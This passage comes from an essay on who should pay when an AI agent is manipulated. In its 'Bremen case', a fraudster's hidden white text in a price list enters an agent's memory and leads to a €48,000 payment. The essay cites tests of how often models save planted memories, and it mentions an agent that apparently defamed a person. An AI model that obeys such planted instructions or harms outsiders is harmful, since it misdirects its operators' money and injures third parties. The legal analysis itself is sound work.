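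This works well for MJ Rathbun's operator, who could read and edit everything. In the Bremen case, the meaning of "control" is less clear. The fraudster wrote the line, the firm could have deleted it, and the framework author decided that text from a price list could enter memory without anyone's approval. If control means the power to edit, the firm should pay, even though the line was invisible in the document and one of perhaps hundreds in memory. If it means deciding what enters memory, the framework author should pay. Ines could also have opened the memory file, but making her pay €48,000 because she had access would be harsh.

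The proposal also leaves out the weights. In Pulipaka and colleagues' tests, GPT-5.4 saved nearly all the planted memories about actions, while Claude Sonnet 4.6 saved very few. A rule based only on the text would treat the developers of both models the same way.

### Should it stay with the developer?

The large differences between models are the best argument for holding the developer responsible. One improvement in training can protect thousands of firms, most of which know little about hidden text. In *The Costs of Accidents* (1970), the legal scholar Guido Calabresi argued for placing losses on the party that can avoid them most cheaply. When an agent follows instructions from strangers, that party could well be the company that trained it.

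But it depends on the costs. Suppose 10,000 firms use the model, and each has a 2% chance a year of losing €48,000 this way, for a total expected loss of €9.6 million. Better training costs €2 million a year and prevents 80% of the losses, a net saving of about €5.7 million. Alternatively, each firm could phone its suppliers on a known number before paying a new account. If this costs €300 per firm a year and prevents 95% of the losses, it saves about €6.1 million, slightly more than training does. At €400 per firm, it saves only €5.1 million, and training is better. These numbers are invented, but in this example a difference of €100 per firm changes which option is better. Better training might also have saved Ines's photographs, which phoning suppliers would not have done.

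A developer also can't prevent these losses alone. The model received the fraudster's line as ordinary text, with no sign that the letters were white or that a stranger had written them. Dash and colleagues found that attacks on the same weights succeeded far more often in Hermes than in OpenClaw. If the developer paid for every loss, framework authors would have less reason to make their scaffolds safer, and firms would have less reason to check by phone.

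### Should they share it?

Shared responsibility fits the facts best, because any one of several parties could have prevented the payment. The danger is that if each is only partly responsible, none of them will pay for the loss.

Suppose a court could hear a claim for the firm's loss and assigned 50% of the blame to the fraudster, 25% to the firm, 10% each to the framework author and the model developer, and 5% to the skill author. Suppose each lawsuit would also cost the firm €10,000 that it couldn't recover. If everyone paid only their own share, the firm could win €4,800 from the framework author, €4,800 from the developer and €2,400 from the skill author, so none of these lawsuits would be worth bringing. Since the fraudster has vanished, the firm would bear the whole loss, and the companies would have no financial reason to change anything.

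The result is different if liability is joint and several, meaning the claimant can recover everything from any one liable party. The firm could then sue the framework author alone for €36,000, the loss minus its own 25% share, and keep €26,000 after costs. The framework author could try to recover part of the €36,000 from the developer and the skill author.

The Directive uses joint and several liability, so Ines could claim her full €900 from any liable manufacturer. A company that integrates a small firm's software can agree by contract not to seek reimbursement from that firm, which protects people like the freelance programmer without reducing what Ines receives.

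This can be unfair to the party that pays. The framework author would have to cover most of the fraudster's share, even though the court gave it only 10% of the blame. But somebody has to bear that share, and a company that sells thousands of agents can spread the loss by buying insurance and raising its price slightly, which a customer who loses money once can't do.

For people outside the arrangement, such as the unpaid supplier or a stranger whom an agent defames, the fairest rule would probably make the operator liable first and for the full loss. The operator chose to run the agent, and outsiders can usually find out who the operator is. The operator could then recover money from the framework author, the developer or a skill author whose product was unreasonably easy to misuse. This keeps the advantages of shared liability without making the victim work out who wrote each line.

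It would have done little for Scott Shambaugh, because MJ Rathbun's operator was anonymous. It also requires records, because an operator that can't show where a line in memory came from will struggle to prove that somebody else's product let that line in, and will usually have to pay the whole amount itself.
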